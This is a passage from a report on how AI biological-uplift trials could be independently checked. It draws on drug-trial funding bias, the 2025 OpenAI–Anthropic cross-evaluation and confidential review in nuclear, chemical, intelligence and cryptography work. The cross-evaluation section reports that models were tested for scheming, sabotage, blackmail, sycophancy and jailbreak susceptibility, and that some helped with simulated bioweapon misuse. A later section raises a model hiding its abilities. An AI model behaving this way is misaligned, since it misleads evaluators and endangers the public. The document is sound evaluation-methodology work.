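Economists have found a similar effect by comparing trials of the same drugs with different funders. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, estimates that a psychiatric drug looks substantially more effective when its manufacturer pays for the trial. ScienceBlog gives the example of the antidepressant Effexor, which beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by its maker but in only one of three with other funding. With so few trials in the second group, a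 gap like this would occur by chance about one time in eight if funding made no difference, but Oostrom's wider finding is based on many more drugs. Oostrom attributes much of the funding effect to unfavourable trials going unpublished, and suggests that preregistration may be an effective remedy.

A later study suggests that the sponsors' data were much more trustworthy than their conclusions. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, by some of the researchers behind the 2006 paper, pooled 78 trials with 13,558 participants. The researchers chose the outcomes in advance and took the numbers from the full results instead of the sponsors' summaries. Sponsorship then had no significant effect except for one pair of drugs, and leaving out the company-funded trials did not change the findings. In two trials, the maker of aripiprazole even found its own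 drug less effective than olanzapine.

That supports sharing the counts for every agreed endpoint, whoever runs the trial. But the researchers excluded trials in which nobody was blinded, because their earlier work had found such trials favoured the sponsor. In an uplift trial, participants always know whether they have AI, so fixed endpoints may protect less against this bias than they did for antipsychotics.

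### How the same choices arise in an uplift trial

The main choices in a drug trial have close counterparts in an uplift trial.

| Choice in a drug trial | Counterpart in an uplift trial | Tends to raise measured uplift | Tends to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | The model's safeguards, tools and usage limits | Safeguards off, all tools available | Safeguards on, few tools |
| How fast the dose rises | Training and help with prompts | Several days of coaching | No training |
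| Comparison drug | What the control arm may use | Internet without AI | Internet with an older AI model |
| Which patients take part | Which participants take part | People who use AI well | People who rarely use it |
| Outcome measured | Endpoint | Score on a written plan | Finished laboratory work |

Each of these choices can have a respectable reason, so the choice alone does not show that a team was biased.

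Suppose 20 percent of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone and 25 percent with last year's public AI model. With a new model, 30 percent succeed without training and 40 percent after a week of coaching. The new model's developer compares untrained users of the new model with a control arm that uses last year's model, and reports a risk ratio of 30 / 25, or 1.2. A rival developer compares coached users of the new model with a control arm that has only the internet, and reports 40 / 20, or 2.0. Both figures are accurate, and a reanalysis of either trial would find no errors.

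Two trials run by parties with opposite interests can still be useful, because readers who see contradictory results know to check the methods. The antipsychotic results looked suspicious only because more than one manufacturer had published trials of the same drugs. If both trials of the new model were secret, only someone who had seen both protocols could notice that the trials addressed different questions.

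### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The closest public case among AI developers is an exercise that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in June and July 2025, with results published that August. Each company ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. The exercise had no AI arm or control arm, so it was not an uplift trial.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface, after Anthropic had relaxed some safeguards. The tests covered whether the models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, whether users could talk them out of their safety training, how often they made things up, and whether they schemed. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for behaviour such as flattery, sabotage and blackmail. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of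 Anthropic's results, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models or o3 to help with simulated misuse, including the development of biological weapons. This measures a model's willingness to answer, but an uplift trial would have to find out whether the answers helped anyone.

Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most of the qualities it tested. OpenAI found that the Claude models did slightly better than o3 at resisting users who tried to override a developer's instructions, but worse on its jailbreak tests. These mixed results are some evidence against crude bias against a rival, but they don't rule out leniency, since two companies that wanted to stay on good terms might publish similar results.

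The methods may have introduced unintended bias. For one test of Claude, OpenAI reused prompts that people had found to work against particular OpenAI models. The test could have missed weaknesses specific to Claude and so made Claude look safer. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results. It also mostly used a text-based set-up that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. In an uplift trial, a set-up like that could make a rival's model less helpful and so understate its uplift.

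OpenAI published scores and example conversations, acknowledged errors by its automated grader, and warned that it was not aiming for exact comparisons because each company knew its own models better. Anthropic released some of its testing materials. But neither company had to share a hazardous rubric or participants' records, so the exercise is weak evidence that the two could exchange a confidential trial.

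It also came too late to affect the release of the models involved, which were already public. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared. In 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had come close to a new agreement. No results from a second round are publicly known as of early December 2026.

### Who paid for the Active Site trial, and who advised on it

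Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, both helped fund the Active Site trial, and each had one seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues name ten board members, so the two funders held a fifth of the seats.

The funders had no authority over the design, but they could have influenced it, because the team consulted them on parts of it. Hong and colleagues also thank 15 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with design and operations. Some help was unavoidable, since only the developers could switch off their models' filters.

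The design does not appear intended to produce a null result. The AI arm used current models without filters, and the team expected AI to more than double completion of the core sequence. A sponsor hoping to hide uplift would more likely have kept the filters on and skipped the training. The demanding endpoint made uplift hard to detect, but independent forecasters also expected many more people to finish.

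Readers have to infer this from the design because the paper doesn't specify what each company's staff suggested. A future team could publish a short list of the suggestions it received from funders and developers and mark the ones it adopted. Most of the list would be safe to publish, and a cleared reader could check the rest.

### Hiding which model is being tested

A neutral contractor can put every model behind the same plain interface and label them A, B and C, much as Heres and colleagues disguised the drugs. Participants and graders then couldn't favour a company they like or mark down one they distrust. This works best when a trial compares several models. Participants in the control arm will still know they have no AI.

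The disguise can also fail. A model's output sometimes includes its name, and regular users may recognise a model's style or the way it refuses. The team can check by asking participants at the end which model they had. With three models and 90 participants, guessing would produce about 30 correct answers, so 50 would be strong evidence that participants could tell which model they had.

Graders should not see the chat logs, which reveal more than a finished plan does about which model a participant used. If an AI system helps with the grading, it should come from a company with no model in the trial. Whoever connects the models to the interface will still know which model is which, so that person should have no part in recruitment, grading or analysis.

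### Drawing the second team by lot

A developer that can choose who repeats its trial may pick a lenient team. Drawing the team at random from a qualified pool removes that choice. Suppose two of six teams are lenient. A developer could always choose one of them, but a random draw would pick one only a third of the time. If two teams were drawn at random to each repeat the trial, both would be lenient in one case out of 15.

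Random assignment also weakens the temptation to trade favours. If a developer checks another organisation's trial in a pool of eight, that organisation would have only a one in seven chance of checking the developer's next trial. Random assignment would not help if every organisation in the pool preferred low uplift, and the pool for laboratory work may be too small for a meaningful draw. A competitor about to launch a model would also have to be excluded, which would shrink the pool further. No public uplift trial is known to have chosen its second team at random.

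### Paying from a common fund

Developers could pay into a shared fund that hires the contractors, so that no contractor depends on the company whose model it is testing. The fund should commit the money before the results are known and promise contractors several years of work whatever they find. Government institutes similarly need guaranteed access to models for a fixed period that a developer can't cut short after a bad result.

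Pooling companies' money removes one company's influence but leaves any interest the companies share. Money from foundations or governments would dilute that interest, though those funders have their own views about how dangerous AI is. A small field can also come to depend on one fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the Forum's AI Safety Fund supported SecureBio's development of the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio later helped run the computer-based novice trial, which used that test. Some of its researchers re-examined the Active Site trial, which the Forum had also helped to fund.

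Refusing industry money altogether also has a drawback, as Heres and colleagues warn that independent studies are often too small to detect a difference. Of the antipsychotic trials they reviewed, the nine without company funding had between 9 and 113 patients per group. A laboratory uplift trial large enough to detect a doubling would probably cost millions of dollars.

### Outside graders and a right of reply

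Outside graders can stop a developer from marking a rival's trial harshly or its own generously, but they can't correct a decision to leave participants in the AI arm untrained or to give the control arm an older model. Cochrane found that sponsored studies were better blinded but still more favourable to the sponsor, which suggests that outside grading alone is not enough. Outsiders should therefore also review the protocol before the trial begins. For drug trials, Heres and colleagues suggest letting regulators see the protocol beforehand and naming any outside experts who advised on doses.

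One suggestion for trials of competing drugs is to ask the competitor what dose of its drug to use, because a manufacturer knows its own product best. Copying this directly would be a mistake in an uplift trial. A drug company wants its drug to work, so it will recommend a good dose, but an AI developer may benefit if its model helps participants less. The testers could instead ask for the settings the developer recommends to its biology customers, who pay for the model to be useful. If the two sides still disagree, the testers could randomly assign participants in the AI arm to either the developer's settings or the testers' settings, though this would leave fewer people in each comparison.

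The developer should also see the results before they are final, because it may spot an error, such as a test of the wrong version of its model. Grading errors need more care, since a developer has a reason to point out only those that make its model look more dangerous. Suppose graders pass 16 of 40 plans in the AI arm, including four wrongly, and wrongly fail four others. The true pass rate is 40 percent. If the developer successfully challenges the four wrongful passes and nobody looks for wrongful failures, the rate drops to 30 percent. To prevent this, independent graders should re-mark the disputed plans together with a random sample of the others from both arms, without knowing which are disputed. If they find wrongful failures in the sample, they should re-mark every plan before anyone changes the result.

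## How secret work is checked by several teams in other fields

Second teams have confidentially checked sensitive work in nuclear weapons, chemical weapons analysis, intelligence and cryptography. These fields offer the closest parallels to a confidential check of an uplift trial.

### Nuclear weapons laboratories that assess each other's designs

The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, so it can't check a warhead by detonating it. Two government laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore (LLNL), design the nuclear parts of US warheads, and a third, Sandia, handles the non-nuclear parts. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes how much Los Alamos and Livermore have come to depend on reviewing each other's work.

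In 2008 the directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories and the agency that oversees them set up a yearly exchange. A team at one laboratory assesses the other's nuclear weapons with its own computer models and reports directly to the director responsible for those weapons. According to *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020), four Livermore teams assess Los Alamos weapons.

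The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* gives these teams access to all data from past underground tests and from inspections of stored weapons, including weapons they are not assessing. The teams must do their own calculations and experiments. Each director must also set up a "red team" that includes experts from the other two laboratories to challenge the director's assessment and any evaluation by the rival laboratory.

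Los Alamos and Livermore use different computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves. When their teams get similar results with different methods, both laboratories tend to trust the results. When the results differ, the teams look for the reason, which has resolved some long-standing disagreements about plutonium. The National Academies recommended keeping the two sets of methods separate. Some observers worry that this independence is eroding, because staff move between the laboratories and officials encourage code sharing. Uplift teams that hire from the same small group would similarly risk sharing errors.

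Some of the most useful reviewers came from outside. At Sandia, in-house reviews missed a mathematical error in the safety design of a warhead's firing system. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it, and the US Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. Someone with experience of nuclear fuel, but not weapons, suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it. The laboratories chose these examples themselves, and there is no public count of the errors their reviews missed. The examples are still a reason for teams checking an uplift trial to include someone from outside biosecurity, such as an education researcher who studies how people learn practical skills.

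The most thorough check began in 1996 and 1997, when two separate teams started a multiyear evaluation of the design, test history and condition of one warhead, the W76. Smaller, less formal reviews later replaced it because they seemed less cumbersome. Organisations that exchange uplift trials may also find that a modest yearly check lasts longer than an ambitious one.

The yearly exchange has no winner and does not decide anyone's funding, which current and former directors consider important to its success. In the competition to design a new "Reliable Replacement Warhead", by contrast, each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting that included officials from the Defense Department, the future customer. The criticism improved both designs but left lasting resentment. The National Academies recommended that in future competitions, officials write down the selection criteria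 beforehand and let the teams answer technical criticism before anyone presents the results to outsiders.

Two AI developers that check each other's trials could easily end up in the second situation, since a release date may depend on the result. They could lower the tension by letting their technical staff discuss a disagreement privately for a fixed period. They should still issue the agreed public statement afterward, or the private discussion could be used to hide the disagreement.

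Livermore's teams give Los Alamos preliminary reports and brief its director in August. The director signs the yearly letter to the government by the end of September, but the teams' final written reports are not due until December. Readers of the letter therefore get the director's summary of the rival teams' findings before the final reports exist. A contract for uplift trials should avoid this weakness by requiring the second team to finish its report before the developer relies on the original trial.

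In 2007 GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported that the final nuclear assessment includes unaltered copies of the laboratory directors' reports. This gives officials higher up less opportunity to soften a director's conclusions. A developer's safety committee could likewise receive the second team's report unaltered. But the nuclear assessment took about 14 months, far too long for companies that release several models a year.

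The yearly exchange assesses weapons already in the stockpile, so its success would be little evidence that new components were ready. In December 2024, GAO reported that only 17 of the 79 technologies officials were tracking in two weapons programmes had reached the required level of readiness when development began. This doesn't show that the exchange failed, because it assesses a different stage of the work.

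### Chemical samples with known contents

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, needs laboratories it can trust to analyse samples from a suspected attack. In 2024 it had 30 designated laboratories in 25 countries. It normally requires each one to prove its ability in a yearly proficiency test (OPCW, 2025).

The OPCW sends the laboratories test samples, and they must identify any chemicals relevant to the treaty. They do not know what the samples contain and cannot work from a short list, because the treaty covers an enormous range of chemicals. One outside laboratory prepares the samples, and another evaluates the answers. Livermore, one of the laboratories tested, had 15 days to analyse six samples, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*.

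Each laboratory receives a letter grade for each test. Under the rules in OPCW (2022), a laboratory needs at least two As and one B in its three most recent consecutive tests to pass. A laboratory with grades of A, A and B passes. If it gets another B in the next test, its latest three grades are A, B and B, and it fails.

Using three tests makes the result depend less on any single test, but luck still matters. A laboratory that gets an A nine times out of ten, and otherwise a B, would meet the standard in about 97 percent of three-test periods. One that gets an A only six times out of ten would still meet it in about 65 percent. Repeating the test every year gives the OPCW more chances to notice the weaker laboratory.

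After a failure, the OPCW may suspend the laboratory or withdraw its designation. In both cases, the OPCW stops sending the laboratory authentic samples, though the laboratory may still do other tasks (OPCW, 2024). The penalty therefore protects investigations that depend on accurate analysis, but doesn't shut the laboratory down.

Grading took some work even though the organisers knew the right answers. After the third official test, OPCW (1998) revised its evaluation procedure and added the interpretations evaluators had been using. An uplift team should also expect to revise its rubric and record each interpretation so that another team can apply it.

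The laboratories also know when they are being tested. Armando Alcaraz, who led Livermore's work, told Forensic Magazine that staff start preparing their instruments and quality-control samples as the date approaches. The format can also be easier. LLNL's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* describes tests in which each set contained one container identified as the sample and one as a blank, whereas in a real investigation the laboratory would receive three unidentified containers holding the authentic sample, a control and a blank. A good grade may therefore overstate how well a laboratory would do in an emergency.

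In their joint exercises, the government AI institutes tested models, whereas the OPCW tests the laboratories themselves. Uplift teams could copy the OPCW's approach for parts of their work that have a known answer. An organiser could have a laboratory carry out 20 harmless written plans, ten of which work and ten of which fail, and then ask each team's graders to tell them apart. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about one time in 50. Graders who did no better than chance would have to improve before they judged a secret trial.

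To test the analysts, the organiser could plant a few errors in an invented dataset and see who finds them. A team could also test its whole procedure by giving both arms the same AI system. The true uplift would then be zero, so a large difference would suggest a problem with recruitment, assignment or grading, or very bad luck. This second test would need about as many participants as a real trial and is practical only for short written tasks.

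### Team A and Team B

In 1976 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) let outsiders challenge its estimates of Soviet military strength. A presidential advisory board had pushed for the exercise because some of its members thought the agency was underestimating the Soviet Union. The CIA's own analysts were Team A. Three outside groups, together called Team B, used the same secret intelligence to study Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic aims.

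The third group, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became the most influential. It acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately chosen members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than most intelligence analysts did. The group concluded that the CIA had badly misjudged Soviet intentions.

The group then made serious errors of its own. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. It also found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a system for detecting submarines without sound. The group did not take this as a sign that no such system existed, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one without the Americans noticing.

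The board had some reason to want the CIA's estimates challenged, because in the 1960s the agency had underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build. But a 1989 CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had repeatedly exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Team B had therefore pushed the agency to raise estimates that were already too high.

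The second team had access to the same secret records, but its members' shared beliefs still influenced its work. In 1978 a US Senate committee criticised the choice of members because they represented only one segment of opinion. A better exercise would have included people who thought the CIA was too pessimistic and asked each side for a prediction that officials could check within a year or two.

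A second uplift team could repeat the mistake about submarines. If its members are sure that AI helps novices, they may treat a null result as proof that the participants were badly trained or the model was hiding its abilities. A team sure that AI is harmless could dismiss a large gain just as easily. Whoever appoints the team should therefore include people who expect different results.

### Secret weaknesses in encryption

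In a more recent example, US agencies warned on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He would not name the affected algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

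On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding their methods.

The public can't tell how much replication took place in what look like two independent discoveries and an outside confirmation, because the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. Their results in effect confirm each other only if the weaknesses were the same.

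The British confirmation is also hard to interpret. Whitehouse said the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, but Martin does not report whether British cryptographers had checked the mathematics themselves. Whitehouse also mentioned a single discovery, and did so two days before the companies described their findings, so the confirmation may not cover all of them. A government that confirms a secret uplift result should at least say whether it read a summary, reanalysed the data or ran a new trial.

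Outsiders have little information to judge by. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the US government will not name the affected encryption and that the experts who could explain the problem are staying quiet. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the National Security Agency has stopped AI cryptography research at the companies. Such a halt may keep new attacks from spreading, but it also prevents one company from using its models to check another's result.

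Unlike uplift researchers, cryptographers can sometimes prove a result by demonstrating it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) discusses an earlier attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The attack ran in a few hours against a weakened version, so anyone with the code could check that it recovered secret keys and signed chosen messages. Without sharing the code, a company could still prove that such an attack works. The checker would choose a message, and the company would return a valid signature that it could not have produced without breaking the system.

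A result that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to check, because the attack may still take too long to run. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem matches the researchers' claim. The December weaknesses may only make attacks somewhat faster, since neither the companies nor the British agency sees an immediate threat.

A developer can't demonstrate uplift in front of a checker in the same way, because one successful novice proves almost nothing.

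Separate searches can still help if the teams compare what they found. Suppose two reviewers independently look for faults in an uplift trial's protocol. The first finds ten and the second finds eight, including four that the first also found. The second reviewer therefore caught 40 percent of the faults the first one found. If that reviewer caught 40 percent of all the faults, there are 8 / 0.4, or 20, in total. The two reviewers have found 14 between them, so about six remain. This estimate will be too low if both reviewers notice the same obvious faults and miss the same subtle ones, but a small overlap would still be a useful sign that there are more to find.

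### Right answers and lasting budgets

The four fields differ in what can settle a disagreement and in who keeps the checking going.

| Work being checked | What can settle a disagreement | Who keeps the checking going |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Past explosive tests and new non-explosive experiments | Permanent government laboratories |
| Chemical analysis | The known contents of the test samples | An international body with yearly tests |
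| Estimates of Soviet forces | Later events, often years afterwards | Nobody, since the exercise was temporary |
| Cryptography | A working attack or a proof | Companies and government agencies |
| Uplift trials | More trials, which may share the same faults | Funders and developers, usually one trial at a time |

An OPCW evaluator can look up what the organisers put in a sample. Weapons scientists can check whether a computer model reproduces the results of old explosions, even though they have no new ones to learn from. Uplift trials have no comparable reference, because nobody has a record of how much AI helped a representative group of real attackers, and no researcher could ethically create one. If one trial finds a risk ratio of 1.2 and another finds 2.0, there is no known value to show which is closer to the truth.

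The weapons laboratories also have far more people and money than the Active Site trial, which depended on four people and had no comparable second team available to repeat it. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) counts about 59,000 contractor employees at eight government-owned sites and describes a 20-year plan with 46 investments in research facilities. Even so, GAO found that officials had not fully assessed the cost of the scientific workforce they would need.

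Steady funding would let a second uplift team keep its laboratory, graders and security clearances between trials. The team would still have a harder job than the scientists at Livermore, who assess the same few weapons every year and can build on their earlier modelling. The uplift team would often have to start again with a new AI model before it had finished checking the last one.
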